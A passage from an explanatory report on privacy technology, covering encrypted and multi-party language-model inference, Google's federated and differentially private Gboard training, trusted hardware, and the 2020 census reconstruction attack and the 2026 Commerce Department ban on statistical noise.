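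Fan and colleagues do not report how long the model takes without encryption, but we can estimate it roughly. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, or about 2 trillion for this prompt. An H100 can perform hundreds of trillions of operations a second, so an unencrypted pass should take about a hundredth of a second. By this estimate, encryption slows the model by a factor of more than 30,000. Das and colleagues cite an estimated slowdown of roughly 10,000 times for transformers in general.

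Processors with faster arithmetic would not help much without faster memory. Garimella and colleagues found that the basic operations of CKKS perform only about 0.1 integer operations for every byte they move to or from memory, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for data.

Users of Llama 3 8B can also keep their prompts private more simply, by running the model on their own computers. Its parameters are public and take up about 16 gigabytes, so it can run on a good home graphics card. Encryption would be more useful for models that are too large to run at home or that a company keeps secret. But a larger model would take even longer to run on encrypted prompts, and in THEMIS the user's computer converts tokens into numbers with a table from the model, which a secretive company might not want to share.

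### From one pass to a full answer

One pass over the prompt gives only the first token of an answer. Each later token needs another pass, because it depends on the tokens before it. Ordinary software stores its results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, so each new pass processes only the latest token. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) introduces an encrypted version of this cache. With Llama 3 8B, the system generates a token in just under 100 seconds on a graphics processor. At 100 seconds per token, a 300-token answer (about 200 words) would take more than eight hours.

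Generating text takes much longer per token than reading a prompt, which took THEMIS about 3 seconds per token. One reason is that a single token's 4,096 numbers fill only an eighth of a ciphertext's slots, and an operation takes as long on a mostly empty ciphertext as on a full one. Cachemir fills the empty slots with copies of the token's numbers, which reduces the number of rotations. In tests without a graphics processor, it was 67 times as fast as THOR and 49 times as fast as MOAI, neither of which can add new tokens to a cache.

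Encrypting only part of a prompt also saves time. Fan and colleagues cite a system by Park and colleagues that processed 4,096 tokens with Llama 2 7B in 85 seconds on eight graphics cards, with only the last 128 tokens encrypted. This could suit someone with a short private question about a long public document. Even so, Lim, Agrawal and El Abbadi (2026), in *Private LLM Inference with Homomorphic Encryption*, judge existing encrypted systems to be "far from practical deployment".

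### The accuracy lost to approximation

Fan and colleagues tested their polynomials on eight passages of Wikipedia text. Without encryption, the polynomials raised the model's perplexity (lower is better) from 12.67 to 12.79, or about 1%. The relaxed error limits did no worse than the strict ones.

The increase in perplexity was small, but about a hundred times the limit the researchers had aimed for. They had chosen the error limits by adding random errors to the model and requiring that perplexity rise by no more than 0.001. A polynomial makes the same error every time it receives the same input, and such errors may build up over the model's 32 layers in a way that random ones do not.

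CKKS and bootstrapping add further errors, but the researchers left the encrypted model's perplexity blank in their results. The only check of its output they reported used one 128-token prompt, and the model gave the expected next token in all three runs. That is too little evidence to show that a long encrypted answer would be as good as an ordinary one.

Changing the model itself can save far more time, but it loses more accuracy. Garimella and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 125 million parameters on computer code. They removed GeLU, a function replaced in the encrypted model by a polynomial of degree 127, and then merged the two matrices on either side of it into one.

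| Feed-forward block | Perplexity | Encrypted time per layer |
|---|---|---|
| With GeLU | 2.69 | 62.2 seconds |
| Without GeLU | 3.38 | 14.9 seconds |
| Without GeLU, matrices merged | 3.34 | 5.4 seconds |

The merged version was 11 times as fast, but its perplexity was 24% higher. Garimella and colleagues suggest that better training methods could recover some of the lost quality.

### Splitting the prompt between several parties

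Secure multi-party computation avoids most of this extra arithmetic. In the version Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe in *FESC*, the software splits each number into two random shares that add up to it. To share the number 7, it could give one party 12 and the other −5. Neither share reveals anything on its own. To add two shared numbers, each party adds its own shares, without sending any messages.

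To multiply two shared numbers x and y, the parties have to communicate. They start with shares of two random numbers, u and v, and of their product, w, all prepared in advance. They then reveal α = x − u and β = y − v to each other. These differences give nothing away, because u and v are random and secret. Finally, the parties calculate shares of the product from

xy = w + αv + βu + αβ.

The parties exchange little data for each multiplication, but a language model performs a huge number of them. One step in Llama 3 8B multiplies 14,336 pairs of numbers for every token in each of the 32 layers, which makes 59 million pairs for a 128-token prompt. If each number is 64 bits, each party sends about 0.9 gigabytes for that step alone. The parties also have to wait for each other's messages many times during a single pass, so a slow connection adds delay.

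Anyone who obtains all the shares can read the prompt. If the user keeps one share, the user's computer has to take part in the whole calculation. If separate servers hold them all, the user has to trust the operators not to collude. Zhu and colleagues list PUMA, which ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, as a three-party system. With homomorphic encryption, the user only has to send the encrypted prompt and wait, and there is no second operator to trust. But homomorphic encryption is slower. In the AlexNet tests by Trieu and colleagues, multi-party computation was 58 times as fast.

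Several systems combine the two methods. FESC, built by Zhu and colleagues, uses CKKS for matrix multiplications and secret shares for functions such as exponentials, and it does not need bootstrapping. It also avoids attention, which compares every token with every other and therefore needs 256 times as many comparisons for a prompt 16 times as long. Instead, it runs Mamba-2, a type of model whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. A 12-layer model processed 2,048 tokens in 77.3 minutes on one A100 graphics processor, or 36 minutes on four. According to Zhu and colleagues, no earlier system had processed more than 1,024 tokens from start to finish on a single one.

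### What the server can still learn

The server running THEMIS learns the length of the prompt and the processing time. With FESC, the server also sees the size of each message and whether the calculation stopped early. FESC follows a fixed schedule, so its running time reveals little beyond the length of the input. Users could hide the length by padding every prompt to the same size, but they would have to wait for the server to process the padding. A server that generates an answer one token at a time can also count the tokens.

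Both systems assume that the server follows the protocol. A dishonest operator could run a cheaper model and return its answer, and neither system is designed to detect this.

Once decrypted, an answer reveals as much about the training data as it would have without encryption. Encryption may even help an attacker, because an operator who cannot read prompts or answers can neither notice attempts to extract memorised text nor filter the output. Defences such as MemGuard would have to work on encrypted scores, which would mean approximating their calculations with more polynomials. Differentially private training avoids this difficulty because it is finished before the first prompt arrives.

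### The lattice results of November 2026

The security of CKKS depends on a problem called Ring-LWE, where LWE stands for "learning with errors". An attacker sees many pairs of a random polynomial a and a × s + e, where e is an error, and has to find s. Without the errors, this would be simple algebra. The problem involves structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers had believed that even quantum computers could not solve it efficiently.

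In late November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by one of its AI models, that solves some versions of two related problems, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. Its running time grows roughly as n^(log n), much more slowly than exponentially, where n is the degree of the polynomials. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the two problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", but that the algorithm appears impractical even on a large quantum computer.

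The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers, assessed what the attack means for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the US standards built on structured lattices. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to keep their existing timetables for adopting the new standards.

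These assessments do not discuss homomorphic encryption and may not apply to it, because the attack's advantage grows with the degree. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the attack requires extremely large degrees. The standards use 256, 512 or 1,024, while THEMIS uses 65,536. None of the assessments gives the resources an attack would need at that degree, so they do not show whether the new algorithm would be better than older ones against CKKS. The new algorithm would need a large quantum computer in any case.

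CIRG recommends that organisations use the highest security level each application can support, and Ryan recommends reassessing the strength of the standards' keys. Neither suggests that homomorphic encryption will need larger parameters. Designers have relied on published parameter sets, such as those in *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption*, which predates the attack. If they had to double the degree, every ciphertext would be at least twice as large but hold twice as many numbers, so the effect on running time would depend on whether a system could fill the extra slots. Raising the degree might also add less security than expected, since CIRG concludes that the US standards' security against quantum computers grows with the degree much more slowly than cryptographers had believed.

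A separate line of attack runs on ordinary computers and uses OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard certain search problems are. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a note written largely by ChatGPT, derives such an attack on Ring-LWE but finds no practical size at which it would beat existing methods. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that for any input that would fit in a computer's memory, OpenAI's algorithm is no better than trying every possibility.

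CIRG expects researchers to improve the quantum attack soon. This matters for prompts that must stay secret for decades, such as those with genetic data, because a server can store today's ciphertexts and decrypt them if a practical attack appears.

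## Google's keyboard models: encryption and noise together

A phone keyboard that learns from its users' typing needs both encryption and noise, because neither the company's server nor the other users who receive the model on their phones should be able to read what anyone typed. Google combines the two in Gboard, its Android keyboard, which uses small language models to suggest the next word, complete phrases and help correct typing.

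### Training on phones

Federated learning trains a shared model on data that stays on people's devices. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google used it. In each round, hundreds or thousands of phones download the current model and train it on their own text. Each phone then uploads an update, which is the change that training made to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, adjusts the shared model and starts another round.

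An update can reveal what its owner typed. Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, extracted Gboard's next-word model from the app. For each of the 9,502 entries in its dictionary, the model has a number called a bias, which makes it more or less likely to suggest that word. The gradient of the model's error with respect to the bias of word k is

∂L/∂b_k = (sum of the probabilities the model gave to k) − (number of times the user typed k).

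The gradient is positive if the user never typed the word. If they did, it is usually negative, because the model rarely predicts a word with certainty. An attacker can therefore find typed words by looking only at the signs. When Suliman and Leith trained the model on the sentence "learning online is not so private", the biases of those six words moved in one direction and all the others in the opposite direction.

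To recover the word order, they used the updated model to generate sentences from the recovered words, and kept those to which it assigned a much higher probability than the original model did. The attack recovered words accurately from as many as 256 short text messages at once. Noise added on the phone made some untyped words look typed, but their gradients were small enough for the attacker to discard them. Noise strong enough to stop the attack also ruined the model.

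The researchers simulated the updates with a public collection of text messages rather than intercepting real uploads. The attack also could not recover names and slang missing from the dictionary. The attacker must see an individual phone's update, and Zhang and colleagues write that Google's service neither logs these updates nor gives anyone access to them. Users have to trust Google on this. Larger models can leak text in a similar way, and *DAGER* (2024) recovered batches of up to 128 texts exactly from the gradients of large language models.

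### Random masks that cancel

The server needs only the sum of the updates. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to compute this sum without revealing any individual update. Each pair of phones agrees on a random mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

In this hypothetical example, each update is a single number, and all numbers wrap around at 100. Phones A and B share a mask of 40, A and C share 25, and B and C share 70.

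| Phone | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 40 + 25 | 70 |
| B | 8 | − 40 + 70 | 38 |
| C | 3 | − 25 − 70 | 8 |

Phone C's result is −92, which wraps around to 8. The three numbers sent add up to 116, which wraps around to 16, the correct sum of 5, 8 and 3. Each number on its own looks random to the server.

Phones often lose their connection. If A drops out before sending its number, the other two add up to 46 instead of 11, because the masks they share with A no longer cancel. Each phone therefore gives the others shares of the secret that generates its masks. If it drops out, enough of the other phones together can help the server remove those masks. But if A's message were only late, the server could then unmask it. To prevent this, each phone also adds a personal mask. The other phones help remove either a phone's shared masks or its personal one, but never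 both.

In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) measured how much extra data the protection makes each phone transfer. With 1,024 phones and updates of about a million 16-bit numbers, each phone transferred 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. Most of the increase comes from using 26 bits per number, which leaves room for the sum across all phones. The rest comes from keys and shares, which take more data as the number of phones grows. With 16,384 phones, the factor was 3.62 for updates of the same length and 1.98 for updates 16 times as long.

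The server needs much more computing time when phones drop out. With 1,000 phones and updates of 100,000 numbers, that time rose from 5 seconds with no dropouts to 414 seconds when 30% dropped out. *LightSecAgg* (So, He and colleagues, 2021) avoids much of the extra work by reconstructing one combined mask, however many phones drop out. In tests with up to 200 users, it made training 8.5 to 12.7 times as fast as the original protocol did. Secure aggregation still takes far less computation than running a whole model under encryption, because it only has to add the phones' updates together.

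The protection also depends on the server's honesty. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* that a malicious server can get around it by sending different models to different phones, no matter how many take part. A server that controls the exchange of keys could also pretend to be all the other phones in a group.

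### What the sum and the model reveal

Even an honest server learns from the sum that someone in the group typed a certain word, though not who. It can learn more by comparing sums from different rounds. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) partly separates the sums to draw conclusions about individual participants. A participant can attack too, because everyone receives the updated model. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) reports tests in which earlier text-recovery methods recovered no exact sentences because too many people's words were mixed together, and it proposes a method designed for such mixtures.

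The masks also don't protect the finished model, which anyone can extract from the app, as Suliman and Leith did. Google therefore adds differential privacy.

### The guarantees and the accuracy

DP-SGD gets much of its privacy from choosing training examples at random. Google cannot choose phones that way, because they take part only when charging and on an unmetered connection. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, instead used DP-FTRL, which clips each phone's update and adds noise that is correlated across rounds, so that much of it cancels as the updates accumulate. The privacy guarantee depends on how often each phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its turns. A timer on the phone enforces a minimum wait, which ranged from two to six days for these models.

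The guarantee covers everything one phone contributes to a training run, so it does not weaken when someone types the same secret many times. It protects a secret less well if many people type it.

Google states the guarantee with a number called ρ (rho), and smaller values mean stronger protection. Across the published next-word models, ρ ranged from 0.25 to 1.86, which corresponds to ε from 4.49 to 13.69 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. These values of ε look weak, but a single ε understates the protection from noise that follows a bell curve. An attacker has to distinguish two bell curves whose centres are √(2ρ) standard deviations apart, so

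true-positive rate ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(false-positive rate) + √(2ρ)),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table applies this limit at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Accuracy is how often the model's suggestions matched the word the user finally typed, compared with the model previously in use.

| Next-word model | Estimated phones | Rounds | ρ | Highest possible true-positive rate | Change in accuracy | Previous model |
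|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.2 million | 930 | 0.48 | 1.7% | +12.49% | Counts of word sequences |
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 530 | 1.86 | 12% | +7.82% | Counts of word sequences |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 0.45 | 1.6% | +0.29% | Neural network without DP |
| US English | 13 million | 2,800 | 1.31 | 7% | +0.11% | Neural network without DP |
| US English, with secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 0.25 | 0.9% | +0.15% | Neural network without DP |

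The large gains in the first two rows come from replacing an older kind of model. In the other rows, the private models were about as accurate as ordinary neural networks, although US users chose their suggestions slightly less often. The private models were first trained on public web text, which saved about 1,000 rounds, so the results do not isolate the effect of the noise.

Secure aggregation made training notably slower. The improvement in ρ for US English came mainly from other changes, which, according to Zhang and colleagues, included better pretraining and stricter limits on participation.

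Each guarantee covers a single training run, and the ρ values of separate runs add up. Google also trained a second German model, with a ρ of 0.89, to rank possible words during typing. A phone that contributed to both this model and the German next-word model could have a combined ρ of 1.37. The guarantees also assumed that Google added the noise correctly, which outsiders could not check.

### Why large numbers make noise cheaper

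The server adds noise once to the sum of all the updates in a round and then divides by the number of phones, so more phones dilute the noise, just as larger batches do in DP-SGD. Xu and colleagues compared rounds of 500 phones at a noise multiplier of 0.54 with rounds of 6,500 phones at a multiplier of 7. After the division, both give noise of about 0.001 times the clipping limit, and the models ended up about equally accurate. The larger rounds had 13 times as much noise to hide each person, but they needed 13 times as many phones to do the work.

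Secure aggregation can keep the total noise low even if people do not trust the server to add it. If each of 6,500 phones added enough noise to hide its own update, the total noise would be about 81 times what the sum needs, since independent noise grows with the square root of the number of phones. But if encryption lets the server see only the sum, each phone can add about 1/81 as much noise. Google used a version of this method, called distributed differential privacy, in the US English model it launched in June 2023.

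A small organisation cannot copy this result because each phone would have to take part in training too often. With a million phones and 6,500 per round, a phone can wait at most 153 rounds between turns, so it takes part about 20 times in 3,000 rounds. With 16.6 million phones, each would need to take part only twice. The model for Portugal, which had the fewest phones, had the weakest privacy guarantee even though it trained for only 530 rounds.

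Suppose a hospital group had 20,000 phones. If 6,500 phones took part in each round, each phone would take part about 1,000 times in 3,000 rounds. With 100 phones per round, each would take part only 15 times, but the noise in the average would be 65 times as large at the same noise multiplier. The group could start from a public model and train for fewer rounds, but it would still lack the millions of users that keep Google's models useful despite the noise.

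### Uploading the text itself

Google's newer system reverses the original idea of federated learning. Phones now upload their training text in encrypted form, and Google's servers do the training inside trusted hardware. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe the steps:

1. Google publishes the training program in a public log, along with the software that will run it.
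2. A phone checks the log, encrypts its text and attaches a policy that names the permitted programs.
3. A key service, which also runs in trusted hardware, releases the decryption key only to a machine that can prove it is running a permitted program.
4. The program trains the model with differential privacy and releases only the noisy results.

Outsiders can inspect the program to confirm that it adds the promised noise. The system also limits restarts after a crash. If the program releases a model every 10 rounds and fails in round 206, it can resume from no earlier than round 200. Otherwise the operator could repeat old rounds, collect several results with different noise and average the noise away.

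Phones do much less work under the new system, so more of them can take part. For a Japanese model, the old system used data from 8.5 million phones over 38 days, less than a quarter of the phones available. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

It also needs less noise for the same guarantee, because the program has all the uploads before training starts and can space out its use of each phone's data evenly. In 5,000 rounds of training an English model, the program used each phone's data at most three times, compared with up to eight under the old system. For a ρ of 0.232, this reduced the required noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16.

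Google tested an English model trained this way in a live experiment with 3.5 million phones in each group. Typing speed and the share of words that users corrected were about the same as with the existing model. Training took three weeks instead of two months, and ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215. By the formula above, the lower ρ reduces the highest possible true-positive rate from 2.5% to 0.7%. So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth of VaultGemma's size.

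### The cost of trusted hardware

Trusted hardware is fast because the processor calculates with unencrypted numbers inside a protected area. Most of the extra work comes from encrypting data that leaves this area, for example on its way to another chip. The table shows the slowdown researchers measured when running language models on Nvidia's data-centre processors.

| Study | Processor | Loss of throughput |
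|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference* | H100 | 4–8%, less with larger batches and inputs |
| Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* | B200 | 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% with standard software |

Small jobs slow down more, because the fixed overhead of moving data makes up a larger share of the total. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the H200. Even a 40% loss is far smaller than the slowdown from homomorphic encryption, which the earlier estimate put at more than 30,000-fold for Llama 3. These figures are for answering queries on graphics processors. Google's keyboard system trains on Intel and AMD processors, and Daly and colleagues do not report its overhead separately.

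To get this speed, users have to trust the chip maker and the physical security of the machine. Since 2025, researchers have published attacks that extract secrets from Intel and AMD trusted hardware using equipment attached to a server's memory. Both companies have replied that their products are not designed to resist such physical attacks. This matters for Gboard because Google runs the servers, and the hardware is supposed to restrict Google's own access.

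Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations. A breach could expose the text people typed, whereas the old system sent only model updates. Google reduces this risk by making the decryption keys expire, for example after 30 days, but an attacker who got in before then could read the text. The noise in models already released would still protect these users from anyone who had only the model.

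## The 2020 US census and the 2026 ban on noise

The US Census Bureau had to decide in public how much noise to add to the tables that states use to draw electoral districts, whereas Google could decide this privately for its keyboard models. The bureau added differentially private noise to the results of the 2020 census, and demographers, state governments and privacy researchers argued about how much it damaged the data. On June 4, 2026, the Department of Commerce, which oversees the bureau, banned noise altogether.

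The Census Bureau has two conflicting duties. Title 13 of the US Code forbids it to publish data that identify a person. But states need its counts of people by race, ethnicity and voting age for every census block, the smallest area it reports on. In a town, a census block is often a single city block.

### Rebuilding records from the 2010 tables

In 2010 the Census Bureau relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the records of some households with those of similar households elsewhere. It assumed that aggregating records into tables would protect the households that were not swapped. Its researchers later tested this assumption with a reconstruction attack on those tables.

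A hypothetical block with three residents shows how the attack works. One table lists a man and a woman aged 40–44 and a girl aged 5–9. A second lists two White residents and one Asian resident, and a third shows that both adults are White. The girl must therefore be Asian. If a table for the surrounding neighbourhood shows that every Asian girl in that age range is seven, the attacker also learns her exact age. The researchers did this for the whole country, treating each published count as an equation and using software to find records that satisfied all the equations.

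The attack produced 308.7 million records, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not). John Abowd, then the bureau's chief scientist, reported in a 2021 court declaration that 46% of the records exactly matched a real person in the same block, and that 71% matched if the age could be off by up to a year.

The rebuilt records had no names, so the researchers linked them to commercial databases of names, addresses, sexes and ages. This gave 138 million apparent identifications, of which 52 million (17% of the population) were correct. With names and ages as good as the bureau's own, an attacker would have correctly identified 179 million people (58%). The attacker would learn each person's race and ethnicity, which the commercial files often lacked.

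### Whether the attack beat guessing

Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper, demographers at the University of Minnesota, objected that the bureau's reconstruction experiment had no control group. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), they placed invented people with random ages and sexes in simulated blocks. Of these, 52.6% matched the age and sex of someone in the block, because many blocks have enough residents for a random combination to fit one of them. Assigning everyone the most common race and ethnicity in their block would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the bureau's 46%.

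Abowd and 13 colleagues replied in *The 2010 Census Confidentiality Protections Failed, Here's How and Why* (2023). They rebuilt the records from 34 published tables, using the age ranges in the block tables instead of exact ages, and showed that at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could contain any error. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could confirm from the published tables alone that every record was correct, which Ruggles and Van Riper's random guesser could never do.

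The reply also focused on people who differ from their neighbours, for whom guessing the most common race in the block is by definition always wrong. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, the researchers could infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

Ruggles and Van Riper were right that the 46% figure proved little, since much of it reflects what anyone could guess about a block. Their test does not address the later result, which concerns people for whom such guesses are wrong. Those 3.4 million people are about 1% of the population, so the attack, like the membership attacks on medical models, was most dangerous to an unusual minority. It is less clear how much the attack could harm them, because the bureau carried it out itself and it revealed race and ethnicity, which neighbours usually know.

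### How the 2020 method worked

The bureau's replacement for swapping, the TopDown Algorithm, adds random noise from a bell curve to counts at six levels, from the nation down to the block. It then adjusts the noisy national counts so that they are whole numbers of zero or more. Next it adjusts the state counts so that they add up to the national ones, and continues level by level down to the blocks. Each state's total population stays exact, as do the numbers of homes and of shared quarters, such as prisons and dormitories, in each block.

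For the redistricting tables about people, the bureau set a privacy-loss budget of ρ = 2.56, the same measure Google's keyboard team used, which corresponds to ε = 17.14 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Tables about housing added ε = 2.47, for an announced total of ε = 19.61. By the formula used for the keyboard models, ρ = 2.56 would let an attacker confirm a true claim about one person's record at most 20% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Later tables about age and households used more budget.

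The bureau then had to divide the budget between places. If it spends a share ρ on one simple table, in which each person falls into exactly one cell, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of

σ = 1/√ρ.

The last column below applies this formula to each level's share. The real noise was larger, because the bureau divided every share again among several tables.

| Level | Share of the budget | Noise if the bureau spent the share on one table |
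|---|---|---|
| Nation | 2.5% | 3.9 people |
| State | 35.1% | 1.1 |
| County | 10.9% | 1.9 |
| Tract (about 4,000 people) | 16.8% | 1.5 |
| Block group | 30.6% | 1.1 |
| Block | 4.0% | 3.1 |

An error of three or four people is negligible in the national population, but it can change which group is the majority in a block of 20.

The corrections make the tables usable, but they add a bias that the noise alone does not. Suppose a county has 1,000 blocks where no members of a small racial group live. The noise makes about half of those counts negative and half positive. If the software simply replaced the negative counts with zero, the errors would no longer cancel. With noise of standard deviation 3.1, these blocks would gain an average of 1.2 members of the group each, or more than 1,200 in total. To keep the county total right, the software would have to subtract the same number from the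 blocks where members of the group do live. TopDown's corrections are more sophisticated, but they also tend to raise small counts and lower large ones.

### Errors in small areas

In April 2021, the bureau ran a trial on 2010 data with ε = 12.2 and found an average error of five people in county populations, or 0.04%. After public comments, it raised ε to its final value of 19.61. It also set a target that, in areas with at least 500 people, the share of the largest racial or ethnic group should be within 5 percentage points of its share in the original count at least 95% of the time.

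The block-level figures were much less accurate. The published 2020 tables include blocks with children but no adults, and blocks with residents but no occupied homes. The bureau advised users to combine blocks before drawing conclusions.

Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues tested how the noise would affect elections in *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting* (2021). They compared the trial data with the published 2010 counts and generated many possible district maps by computer. The trial data systematically undercounted precincts with a mix of races or of Democrats and Republicans, and overcounted more uniform ones. Many states balance congressional districts to within a single person, and the researchers concluded that districts drawn from the noisy counts would probably break the equal-population rule as courts now interpret it.

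Cohen, Duchin and colleagues were more reassuring in *Census TopDown* (2021). Using reconstructed records for Texas, they found that mapmakers could still balance districts reasonably well, and that lawyers could still detect racially polarised voting, which they must show in many Voting Rights Act cases. This is because a district contains thousands of blocks, and most of their errors cancel out. The two studies disagree partly about how much error is acceptable. An error of a few dozen people is trivial in a district of 700,000 unless the law requires districts to be equal to the last person, and that requirement already treats census counts as more exact than they are. From its own follow-up survey, the bureau estimated that the 2020 census had missed a net 5% of Hispanic residents and 3.3% of Black residents.

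Kenny and colleagues also argued that the noise did little to protect privacy, since they could still predict people's race accurately from their surnames and addresses. Privacy experts replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that such predictions rest on general patterns, as in the warfarin case.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection Methods* (2024), by five of the six redistricting researchers, used later data to estimate the errors of both TopDown and the older swapping. After the corrections, TopDown was about as accurate as swapping. The errors of both were generally no larger than other errors in the census, though they could be substantial in places with few people. This is the best evidence on how the 2020 noise affected accuracy, and it suggests that returning to swapping would have improved it little.

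### Noise, rounding and missing cells

The alternatives to noise are coarsening (publishing less detailed figures) and suppression (withholding some figures). For a single count, the table compares one form of coarsening with Laplace noise, which is simpler than the noise the bureau used.

| Method | Standard deviation of the error | Compared with a block of about 10 people | Compared with a county of about 10,000 | Limit on what an attacker learns |
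|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, ε = 1 | 1.4 | 14% | 0.01% | ε = 1 |
| Rounding to the nearest 10 | 2.9 | 29% | 0.03% | None |

Rounding has twice the typical error of the noise but gives no guarantee, because it always turns the same count into the same figure. Suppose an attacker knows that exactly 14 other people in a town receive a benefit and wants to know whether one more person does. The published figure will be 10 if the true count is 14 and 20 if it is 15, so the attacker learns the answer with certainty. For most other counts the rounded figure would reveal nothing, so rounding often protects people, but nobody can guarantee in advance which people it will protect.

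Rounding errors can also build up. If a hundred blocks had four residents each, every count would round to zero, and their sum would be 400 too low. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the sum would typically be off by about 14.

Suppression fails differently, because readers can sometimes work out a blank cell from the published totals. If a county has 20 residents of some group, and two of its three towns have 8 and 9, leaving the third town blank does not hide its count, because subtraction gives 3. The bureau must also blank out a second town, and often cells in other tables that share the same totals. The Economic Innovation Group's *A new threat to economic data* gives the example of a would-be brewer who cannot find out how many people work in a small county's breweries, because the bureau withholds the figure to protect the existing businesses.

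The 2010 attack is the strongest reason to doubt that coarsening alone would protect a census, because the attackers worked from tables that grouped people together, which is already a form of coarsening. Much coarser tables would stop them, but Abowd and colleagues found that the kinds of suppression that resisted reconstruction even partly made the data useless for redistricting.

### The order of June 4, 2026

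The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (DAO 216-26, 2026) covers everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish, with narrow exceptions. It bans noise and makes coarsening the preferred protection. The agencies may use suppression only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would largely defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness.

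The order is about two pages long and cites no measurements of error. The department says that its primary objective is "providing the public with accurate and objective information" and that noise is inconsistent with this. It promises to balance accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity and relevance. The heads of both agencies must have each product evaluated against applicable laws before publication. The order does not override any law, so Title 13 still binds the bureau. If coarsening cannot make a table safe, the bureau must remove cells or withhold the table.

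The Census Bureau gave a fuller explanation in August in *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). It said the 2020 method had raised concerns that noise made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and it called the order "a positive shift" in how the bureau balances its aims. It acknowledged that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and small groups, where the risk of exposing someone is highest.

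The bureau also reads the ban broadly. The order defines noise as random values added to entries in a dataset, but the bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise too, so it cannot go back to its 2010 method. The ban applies only to new products. The bureau may keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more, and outside researchers who work with its confidential records may still publish noisy results under their own names.

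### The objections

In August 2026, the Association of Public Data Users predicted in *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* that the order would lead to less privacy, less usable data, or both. Desfontaines, a privacy researcher, also argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, posted the week after the order, that removing a tool does not remove the trade-off. The evidence from the 2010 attack supports them. Noise let the bureau publish a figure for every block, but made each figure slightly wrong. Without it, the bureau must publish fewer figures or expose more people.

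Users of local data expect to lose the most from the ban. North Carolina's state budget office, NC OSBM (2026), says noise lets the Census Bureau publish more about small places and populations. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported for NPR that there might be less public data for redistricting. Mapmakers could not balance districts to within one person if the smallest areas with published counts held a thousand people.

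Others object to how the department made the decision. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) notes that the order took effect immediately, with no opportunity for public comment, and overrode the agencies' technical expertise. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports data users' complaints about the lack of expert peer review. *Big news on disclosure avoidance* (2026), a post on a forum for federal data users, asked whether coarsening alone could satisfy Title 13, a question the department has not publicly answered in detail.

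The Data Foundation, a research organisation in Washington, took a more neutral view, describing the order as both an instruction about methods and a policy choice about acceptable risk. Elected governments are entitled to make such policy choices, and the bureau made one too when it selected ε = 19.61. No theorem can determine how much privacy to give up for an accurate block count. But a department that values accuracy more can allow a larger ε instead of banning a method. At a high enough ε, the noise in a block would be smaller than the error from rounding. The order rules this out, so it may force the bureau to accept less accuracy for small places than noise would have allowed.

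Opponents of the 2020 method had earlier gone to court. Alabama sued in 2021, and a panel of three federal judges declined to block the use of noise. Republican groups in Florida also sued over the method in 2025. Opponents of the 2026 order have mainly used letters, briefings and questions at public meetings, and no court appears to have ruled on the order by early December 2026.

### The American Community Survey

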